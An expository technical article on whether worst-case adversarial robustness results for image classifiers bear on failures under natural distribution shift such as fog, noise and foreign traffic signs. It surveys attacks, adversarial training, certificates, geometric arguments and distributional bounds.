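# What worst-case adversarial robustness results tell us about failures under natural distribution shift

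## What is measured: attacks, corruptions and natural shifts

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. It is robust to distribution shift if it keeps doing so when inputs differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as weather, a new camera or a new place. Researchers have studied both mainly on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They use different tests for the two and disagree about whether a result from one kind of test supports a claim about the other. This disagreement matters in practice because a developer may want to cite adversarial tests in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

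Someone might compute a change to an image's pixels that makes a car's traffic sign classifier fail. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) trained a small neural network on 47 kinds of American sign. It classified 84.93% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 12.40% after the researchers made small changes of this kind to the pixel values.

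*CURE-TSR* (2017) introduced a collection of traffic-sign images under haze, snow, blur and other conditions at graded severity. Haze hurt some methods more than others, and classifiers that worked on colour images held up relatively well. Rain can be worse than haze. In *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on the collection's clear images had an accuracy of 57.9% in the heaviest simulated rain.

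Then the car crosses a border. Stop signs in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia carry local wording, and China and the United States each have their own design for "no overtaking". Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TSCLIP*, trained six ordinary classifiers on Chinese and Slovenian signs and tested them on eight other collections. Average accuracy ran from about 52% to 61%, and on American signs no classifier in this group got above 27%. (All these figures come from different networks and different pictures, so they don't rank the three troubles by seriousness.)

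For computed pixel changes, the test is whether the network fails on any altered version of an image that stays close to the original, since an attacker needs only one. Nobody picks fog or foreign signs to fool the network, so the relevant measure there is the share of foggy or foreign images on which it fails.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, express both questions in terms of the error set E, which contains every input that a given model gets wrong. The frequency question is how often inputs fall in E under the conditions of use. The existence question is how close E comes to an ordinary image. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. If a thin sliver of errors lay beside every test image, for example, an attacker could always reach it, but random noise would almost never land in it.

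### Distance, budget and adversarial accuracy

"Close" needs a definition. To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a change to the image is also a list of numbers, δ. Researchers usually measure its size with an lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the lp norm is ordinary straight-line length. As p grows without limit, it becomes the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest size the tester allows. A change within this budget is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

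A common l∞ budget is 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, is 32 pixels square and has 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an l∞ size of 0.03 but an l2 size of 1.74, so an epsilon means very little without its norm.

The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which specifies a set of changes to the input, who or what causes them, and, if there is an attacker, what the attacker knows and wants. In the attack on American signs, for example, the attacker knew every parameter of the network and wanted it to give any wrong answer.

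Adversarial accuracy is then the probability that no error lies within epsilon of a test input. In the notation of Ford and colleagues, with d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest error, it is

P[ d(x, E) > ε ], for x drawn from ordinary images.

An image that the model already misclassifies is in E, at distance zero, and counts as a failure. The definition also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the allowed region, which is reasonable for small budgets but less so for large ones.

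### Attacks and adversarial training

Testers can't try every point within the budget, so they search for ones that make the model fail. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse.

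1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss.
3. Move every value a small step, α, in that direction.
4. If the result has left the budget or the valid range of colours, project it back to the nearest allowed point. Return to step 2.

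For an l∞ budget, one round of this is

δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y; θ)) ]

where y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters and Π is the projection. Tadessa and colleagues ran ten rounds. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step and stops.

Adversarial training turns the search into a way of building models. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst* loss small:

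min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

(The E here is an average over training examples, not the error set.) The developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the network has changed. This takes a lot of computation, since ten rounds of PGD add ten gradient computations per batch. But it does work against existing attacks. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran, in which the attacker had full access to the network.

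### Why an attack is not a guarantee

A successful attack on an image proves that an error exists within the budget, but an attack that fails may have missed an error that is there. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the true figure, and the size of the overestimate depends on how good the attack was. For example, at a budget of 0.10, the American sign classifier's accuracy was 17.26% under FGSM and 5.19% under PGD. The weaker search, FGSM, made the same network look more than three times as robust.

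Some defences have rested on this mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradients useless to the attacker. Inputs that caused errors still existed close to the original ones, and attacks that worked around the damaged gradients could find them. Adversarial training has held up much better, but it doesn't come with a proof of robustness either. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the search during training only approximates the worst case, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

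A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius can alter the model's answer. One way to get one is to build the network with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the input by a distance d can never move the network's output scores by more than L times d. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m. With l2 distances, the answer cannot change within a radius of

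m / (√2 · L)

so with L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, no change shorter than about 0.49 can flip the decision. Other methods analyse a finished network. An exact analysis quickly becomes too costly as networks grow, so most verifiers use approximations, which err on the side of caution: they never certify a fragile image, but they do fail to certify some robust ones.

That makes certified accuracy a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Cascading Robustness Verification* with a network that reads handwritten digits. The upper bound on its adversarial accuracy was 48%. One verifier certified 22% of the images, and two verifiers in sequence certified 36%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 36% and 48%, and the gap reflects the limits of the tools rather than a property of the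 network.

Certificates show that an answer is stable but not whether it is correct, which matters for safety claims. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Robust accuracy therefore counts only images that the model classifies both correctly and stably.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

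The usual tests for noise, blur and weather are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 computer-generated common corruptions to standard test images, each at five severities. The corruptions come from four families (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression). Corruption accuracy is the share of correct answers averaged over all corruptions and severities. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), and it scored 95.1% on clean images and 74.6% on corrupted ones.

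Corruption accuracy measures how often a model is right, but only on the benchmark's own mixture of inputs, in which light fog and extreme fog count equally. A real system has an operational design domain (the places, weather, speeds and users its makers intend it for) and an operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs within that domain). Cars in Bergen and Phoenix could run the same network, with the same corruption accuracy, and fail at very different rates.

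Corruptions are also synthetic. A natural distribution shift comes from unmodified real images, and Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, sort the test collections by how people assembled them. In a dataset shift, someone gathers new images of the same classes in a different way. ImageNetV2, for example, is a careful re-creation of the test set for ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which much of this field relies. For traffic signs, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, create a dataset shift by training without any images from a country's region and then testing on that country's signs.

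To measure a consistency shift, the tester takes a video frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look the same to people, and counts the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of them. The score therefore depends on the worst frame, as in an adversarial test, although nobody has altered the images. Taori and colleagues also include ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only natural photographs that one particular network had misclassified.

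Shifts also differ in how they affect the features a model relies on. Core features determine the correct label, while spurious features are merely correlated with it in the training data. A model that relies on spurious features can score very well until it is tested on data where the correlation no longer holds. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) came close to isolating this effect by generating artificial sign images with identical background, noise and rain that differed only in whether the pictogram was German or Austrian. Networks trained on the German designs scored 98.85% on German signs and 82.03% on the current Austrian ones.

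Much of the drop in accuracy came from a few classes. On the Austrian sign for trucks with trailers, accuracy was 1.13%, and the networks often mistook it for the plain truck sign. The German pictogram shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only part of it. An analysis of which pixels had influenced the networks highlighted the front of the truck. Maletzky and colleagues suspect that their networks told the classes apart by small details like how much of the truck is visible, which have nothing to do with a sign's meaning, but they say further experiments are needed to confirm this.

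### Why raw accuracy under shift misleads

Accuracy on shifted data is not enough to compare two models' robustness, because it also depends on how accurate each model is on the standard test. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first loses 5, so the second's one-point lead under shift comes from its higher standard accuracy and is not evidence of greater robustness.

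To separate the two, they plot many ordinary models, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a trend. Call the trend β: for any standard accuracy, it gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a model with no special robustness. Effective robustness is the distance above that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. Relative robustness compares a model f′, which has had some treatment such as adversarial training, with the same model f without it:

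τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful treatment should make both effective and relative robustness positive, but it can easily fail to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trend predicts 79% accuracy under shift for a model with 90% standard accuracy, and 66% for a model with 80%. A treatment takes a model on the trend, with 90% standard accuracy and 79% under shift, and changes those scores to 80% and 70%. Effective robustness is now +4 points, because 70% is above the predicted 66%. Relative robustness is −9 points, because accuracy under shift fell from 79% to 70%. The treated model is more robust than other models with the same standard accuracy, but it fails more often than it did before treatment.

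This happens with real models. On one of the video collections, adversarially trained networks averaged +6.7 points in effective robustness. Those built on ResNet-50, a widely used network design that allows a direct before-and-after comparison, averaged +4.3 in effective robustness and −8.5 in relative robustness.

The right measure depends on the claim. Effective robustness suits a researcher who wants to know whether a method does more than raise or lower accuracy in general. A safety engineer who has to state how often a system will fail in fog needs acc₂ itself, measured in the kind of fog the system will drive in.

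There are four competing views on whether adversarial results bear on claims of that second sort. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial errors and errors in noise have the same cause, so progress on either should bring progress on the other. Some reason that a model that withstands the worst case will also withstand every milder change. Critics reply that small-perturbation tests do not represent real conditions, because fog and foreign signs change the input far more than any budget used in the tests allows. Others hold that the two kinds of robustness conflict, so training for one may reduce the other.

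## The view that adversarial and natural errors have one cause

Ford and colleagues argue that finding errors so close to ordinary images should not be surprising, given how often the same classifiers fail in random noise. They argue that errors fill broad regions with nearly flat edges. For a region of that shape, the distance to the nearest error and the error rate in noise determine each other. If errors lay in thin slivers instead, adversarial accuracy would have little to do with accuracy in noise. If Ford and colleagues are right, an adversarial test is indirectly a test of ordinary reliability.

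### The half-space model

The argument starts with Gaussian noise, which adds to every colour value in an image an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 25 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, which looks like heavy grain.

The simplest classifier is linear. It decides by a weighted sum of the colour values, so the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Everything beyond the plane is an error, which makes the error set a half-space. The error rate in noise then fixes the distance to the nearest error exactly:

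1. Let d be the distance from the clean image x₀ to the plane, and u the direction (of length 1) that leads straight to it.
2. Add noise z. The noisy image is an error if the noise has carried it further than d in the direction u, that is, if u · z > d.
3. The number u · z is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It is therefore normal too, with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has.
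4. So the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t.

Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues work this out for an error rate of 1% in noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n squares, one for each colour value, that average σ² each, so a typical noisy image lies about σ√n from the clean one. With three colour values that distance is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

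The gap grows with dimension because, to cut off the same share of a sphere's surface, a plane must pass relatively closer to the centre in higher dimensions. Noisy copies of an image lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n centred on the clean image, and the error rate is roughly the share of the sphere's surface that the plane cuts off. On a three-dimensional sphere, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface passes at 98% of the radius from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, it passes at about 4% of the radius. A random direction spreads its length over all the dimensions, so hardly any of it points towards a given pole, and nearly all the surface lies close to the equator.

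This explains how a network can survive 99% of random changes of one size and still fail under a chosen change one-twentieth as large. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved a version of it in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a linear classifier with n input dimensions, a change in a random direction must be on the order of √n times as large as the smallest chosen change to cause an error. The same holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions needs a change about √(n/m) times the smallest, which is ten times the smallest if m is 1% of n.

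The formula also implies that the error rate must fall sharply for the distance to grow. For the distance in the worked example to double from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

### Real networks against the prediction

Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula has to be tested on them. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results lay close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than the formula predicted from its noise results.

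These distances are upper estimates, since PGD may miss the nearest error. If the true distances were much shorter, adversarial examples would again be closer than noise can explain. The paper's photograph of a panda shows that this can happen. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack, which can end in any wrong class, found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri (a kind of lemur). A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Unless the network mistook noisy pandas for indris that often, the boundary there is not flat on the scale of the noise.

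*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the shape of these boundaries directly. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the study looked for the nearest error, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, which is good evidence against the sliver picture, because a sliver would be close in one direction and absent from the rest.

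It also means that an image has boundaries near it on many sides, while the half-space model has only one. The formula can still be roughly right in that case. Suppose 50 planes surround an image at right angles to each other, all at the same distance, and 1% of noise samples with σ = 0.1 cross at least one of them. About 0.02% of samples then cross each plane, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.35, whereas the formula predicts 0.23. The true distance is about 1.5 times the prediction, a small discrepancy compared with the factor of 24 that the formula is meant to explain.

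Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundaries and usually brings more wrong classes close to each image. For a given error rate, having boundaries on more sides of an image would put the nearest error farther away, which may partly explain why the adversarially trained network of Ford and colleagues fell off the line. The network would also fall off the line if the attack failed to find its nearest errors.

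### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of flatness. Take Gaussian noise around an image, and an error set E of any shape that catches a share μ of the noisy copies. For every distance ε,

P[ d(x, E) ≤ ε ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ ), for x drawn from the noisy copies,

with equality when E is a half-space. The name comes from an old problem about fences: among all fields of a given area, the round one needs the least fence. Here the problem is to find, among all error sets of a given probability, the one that grows least when every point within ε of it is added, and the solution is a half-space.

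If μ is below one half, setting the left side to one half shows that, for any network, the median distance from a noisy image to an error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.40.

The inequality covers noisy images, though, and the attacks that people worry about start from clean ones. It allows a model that is right everywhere inside a ball of radius 5.71 around a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere outside it. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies of the image fall outside the ball. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one and so is safe from every small attack. The evidence that clean images also lie near errors comes from the measurements of boundary shape in networks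 people have actually trained.

For noisy images, Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking every copy. The measured distances, which are again upper estimates, were already close to the maximum the inequality allows. Adversarial training had increased the distances mainly by reducing the errors in noise, and a network already near the bound has no other way to gain much.

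### Ordinary test errors and the geometry of data

If clean images were spread evenly over a high-dimensional space, ordinary test errors would guarantee that adversarial examples exist, even without added noise. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task with data spread exactly this way in an earlier paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres". The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that could move points only along their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

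Their theorem explains why. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

whatever the model. The error set that stays furthest from everything else is a cap around one pole, and in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, where most points are. Below 100 dimensions the attack found no errors in the fully trained networks. The only escape on this task is to make no errors at all, and that is possible: a simpler network whose form suited the task learned a perfect solution from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples.

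Real images are not spread out like this. Gilmer and colleagues showed it for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by constructing a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were at an average distance of 1.3, so nothing about the digits forces errors to be as close as the network's were.

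Two later papers measured how much of the vulnerability the spread of the data can explain. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found a large gap between the limit that the data impose and the accuracy of the best robust networks. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) sharpened the estimate for CIFAR-10. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, an imperfect classifier could in principle keep an adversarial accuracy above 93%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46%. The geometry of clean data is therefore not the main obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the spheres result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

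Dimension still matters in practice. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on the same photographs at several resolutions. Real image classes occupied such small parts of the space that the existing inevitability theorem they tested gave an empty bound, a probability below zero, yet attacks still became easier as resolution rose. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side cut the mean squared change per colour value that an attack needed by a factor of about 6 on one collection and more than 20 on another. The factor would have been 39 if the nearest error had stayed at a fixed l2 distance, as the half-space model predicts for a fixed error rate in fixed noise. The trend is in the direction the model predicts, but the paper leaves open whether geometry or network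 design causes it.

In some settings, a classifier can also make adversarial errors without making any ordinary ones. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes limits on robustness that apply even to classifiers with zero test error. These limits come from the distance between the classes. If an allowed change can turn an image of one class into a possible image of another, no classifier can label both correctly.

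### Gaussian noise as a check on defences

The half-space model suggests a simple test for defences. If a defence moves errors away from an image, accuracy in noise should rise as well, which anyone can measure by adding noise and counting errors. The test uses no gradients, so a defence that hides them can't distort the result. Ford and colleagues applied it to several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing, which other researchers had already shown to obstruct attacks without removing errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the test would have warned their developers of the problem.

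The noise has to be large for the test to work. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered a flat boundary at distance ε and random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The probability that one of these crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

which shrinks exponentially with the dimension n. They then trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Typically about 90% of test images were open to attack, but among those, only 0.17% changed class under any of 2,000 random changes up to twice as long as the successful attack. At up to ten times the length the figure was about 41%.

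That last figure is hard to explain with a strictly flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a chance of at most about 1 in 5,000 that any of the 2,000 longer changes succeeds. Boundaries on many sides would raise the chance, and so would a weak attack. If the true nearest error were half as far away as the one the attack found, 2,000 tries would almost certainly find an error. Either way, we learn very little from noise that is only a few times longer than an attack, and a model that passes such a test may still have errors next to nearly every image.

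Sutton and colleagues also disagree with Ford and colleagues about the effect of training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate gain in adversarial robustness. In the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, training with large random noise greatly reduced accuracy and did not make the networks much harder to attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect robustness to random changes to differ from robustness to worst-case changes. In a simple model (linear regression with Gaussian inputs), the accuracy lost by withstanding all but a small share of random changes shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, while the accuracy lost by withstanding the worst change does not.

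The link fails outright for an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. The network resists small l∞ changes well, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. With noise that turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. Since nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, a threshold undoes any small change, but it doesn't protect against noise that pushes pixels across it. The decision boundary of such a network is nothing like a plane, so its distance from the nearest l∞ error doesn't indicate how well the network will perform in noise.

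### Beyond Gaussian noise

Ford and colleagues suggest that work on adversarial robustness should go together with better performance under realistic corruptions, not just grain. But they also report that adversarial training made their network worse on images with fog or low contrast. They call the relationship for such corruptions "more complicated", and the mathematics partly explains why.

Prescott and colleagues extended the isoperimetric inequality to noise in which the colour values vary together. For l2 distances, the σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation of the noise in the direction where it varies most. Independent noise varies equally in all directions, so σ stays at 0.1. If the noise instead brightens or darkens the whole image, it adds one shared random number with standard deviation 0.1 to every colour value (plus a trace of independent noise, which the theorem requires).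 Each value changes about as much as before, but nearly all the movement is along a single direction, in which the standard deviation is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. An error rate of 1% then guarantees only that half the altered images lie within 12.9 of an error, which is farther than the noise typically moves an image. A model can therefore make errors under such a change without there being any adversarial example nearby.

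Fog is more like the brightness case than like grain, because it changes neighbouring pixels together and by large amounts. It also isn't Gaussian, so even the extended theorem doesn't strictly apply.

The argument applies even less to a new viewpoint or a foreign road sign. An Austrian truck sign is not a German one with noise added, so there is no clean image at the centre, no σ and no distance to calculate. If misclassified, it belongs to the same error set as the adversarial examples, but only because that set contains every mistake by definition. A network that recognises the German sign by how much of the truck is visible, as Maletzky and colleagues suspect theirs did, could have a wide margin around every German sign, withstand heavy noise, and still fail on nearly every Austrian one.

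## The view that a worst-case result covers milder changes

Another argument for using adversarial results in safety claims needs no assumption about the shape of the error set. If a model answers correctly on every image within distance ε of a photograph, it answers correctly on any of those images that a noisy sensor produces. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for convenience but point out that their mathematics doesn't require intent. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on faster certification, describes certified guarantees as holding for any change within the radius, "no matter its source".

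In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) call adversarial robustness both a "lower bound" on robustness to some natural corruptions and a "proxy" for it. These are different claims. The lower bound follows from logic alone, because if the attacker's allowed changes include the natural ones, accuracy under natural changes can't be lower than adversarial accuracy. The proxy claim extends to changes the attacker isn't allowed, such as random noise with a norm much larger than ε. It relies on decision boundaries being nearly flat, so it is a version of the half-space argument.

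The lower bound holds for decision boundaries of any shape, but only if the natural change lies inside the perturbation set. It also requires the true or certified adversarial accuracy, because accuracy measured under a particular attack may be too high.

### From single images to whole distributions

Safety claims are about error rates over many inputs, so the argument has to extend from one image to a distribution of images. The exact statement comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for models that do well on the worst distribution in some set. Here the set is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is defined by pairing each image in one population with an image in the other that has the same label. Each pairing has a largest distance between paired images, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value that this largest distance can take over all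 pairings.

Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, show that, for a fixed model,

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ] = max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~Q[ L(x, y) ]

where P is the original distribution. The left side is the adversarial risk, and the right side is the worst average loss over all distributions in the ball. The proof is short:

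1. Take any distribution Q in the ball. Some matching turns P into Q without moving any image further than ε.
2. The loss on each moved image is at most the worst loss within ε of its original. Averaged over all images, the loss under Q is therefore at most the adversarial risk.
3. Now replace every image in P with its worst neighbour within ε. The results form a distribution that is itself in the ball, and its average loss equals the adversarial risk. The two sides are therefore equal.

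*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. The second case includes the loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, for which adversarial risk is one minus adversarial accuracy. If a model's true adversarial accuracy is 46%, no shift in the ball can push its error rate above 54%, whatever causes the shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a modern version of the theorem and notes the link to adversarial training. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies it to training images that someone has tampered with within a known budget, and shows that adversarial risk on the altered data is an upper bound on ordinary risk on the original data.

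The matching must preserve labels, which excludes a very common kind of shift, a change in how often each label occurs. If a car moves from a motorway to a city, the proportion of stop signs rises. No matching can turn the old mixture of labels into the new one, so the distance is infinite even if every sign looks the same as before. A model that is worse on stop signs than on other signs will then make more errors, and its overall adversarial accuracy doesn't bound the number.

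### Budgets for the average move

The ∞-Wasserstein ball excludes a distribution if even a small share of its images has moved too far. Other Wasserstein distances limit the average move instead, so an attacker with an average limit of 0.5 can move one image in ten by 5 and leave the rest alone. Staib and Jegelka show that the worst case over a ball defined this way is at least as bad as the adversarial risk, so ordinary adversarial accuracy doesn't guarantee the same accuracy across the ball.

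Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive a bound for this case, with no attacker involved. They have in mind, for example, a system designed on data from a simulator and then used in the real world. If the average move between the two distributions is at most μ, then for any radius R

risk after the shift ≤ adversarial risk at radius R + μ/R

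If the images move by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/R of them can move further than R, and the bound counts all of those as errors. The adversarial risk limits the errors on the rest. With an average move of 0.05 and a radius of 0.5, the shift adds at most 10 percentage points. With an average move of 0.5, the same radius gives a bound of at least 100%, which guarantees nothing. The user also has to know μ, which is hard to establish for conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

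Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the attacker pay for distance instead. Their attacker maximises

L(x′, y) − γ c(x′, x)

where c is typically the squared distance and γ is its price. For any price, the average of this maximum plus γρ is an upper bound on the average loss over all distributions within an average cost of ρ. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, the maximisation has a single peak, so gradient ascent reliably finds the true worst change. But a high price also keeps the changes small, and Sinha and colleagues promise guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness.

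### Whether natural changes fit inside the budget

The CIFAR-10 l∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an l2 length of at most 1.74, less than a third of the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 (5.54). The guarantee applies only if all 3,072 colour values stay within 8 steps of their originals, and with this noise only about a quarter would. Brightening every value by 0.1 also gives an l2 length of 5.54 and exceeds the l∞ budget about threefold.

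Kireev and colleagues measured the average l2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted versions, for all 15 common corruptions at all five severities. Some of their results are below.

| Corruption | Average l2 distance, lightest severity | Average l2 distance, heaviest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
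| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 |

Only 6 of the 75 averages are below 1.74, and none of the 6 is for a weather effect. Even these 6 don't all stay within 8 steps for every colour value. The lightest JPEG compression changes colour values by a root-mean-square of about 7 steps, so it could stay within 8 everywhere only if nearly every value changed by about the same amount. A common l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and only the lightest defocus blur has an average below that.

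These distances compare each image with its own corrupted version. The Wasserstein distance allows any matching of images with the same label, so it could be smaller, though not for brightening. Adding 0.1 to every colour value raises the average of each by 0.1, so under any matching the images must move at least that far on average.

The table also shows that "milder" is ambiguous. Elastic distortion, which bends the image, gets closer to the original in l2 distance as its severity rises. Fog and strong brightening are similarly far from the original, but Kireev and colleagues found that fog reduces accuracy much more. They also found that adversarial training with l2 perturbations of at most 0.1 can improve accuracy on corruptions many times that size. The worst-case bound cannot explain that improvement because it covers only perturbations inside the ball.

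### Changes that do fit

Some ordinary changes lie within the budget. Suppose a system stores each colour value at 16 evenly spaced levels instead of 256. The levels are 17 steps apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a value by at most 8 steps. The loss of quality is visible, but an l∞ guarantee at 8/255 covers it completely. Mild sensor noise can also fit. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.7 steps, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image stay within 8 steps about 99% of the time. The remaining 1% can count as errors, as in the bound of Campi and colleagues.

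For compression, the developer has to measure the largest change to any colour value at the quality setting in use, because an average can hide large changes along edges. The norm also has to suit the disturbance. A single dead pixel can change three colour values by as much as 1, the full range, which is about 30 times an l∞ budget of 8/255. The l1 norm of this disturbance, which sums the absolute changes, is at most 3.

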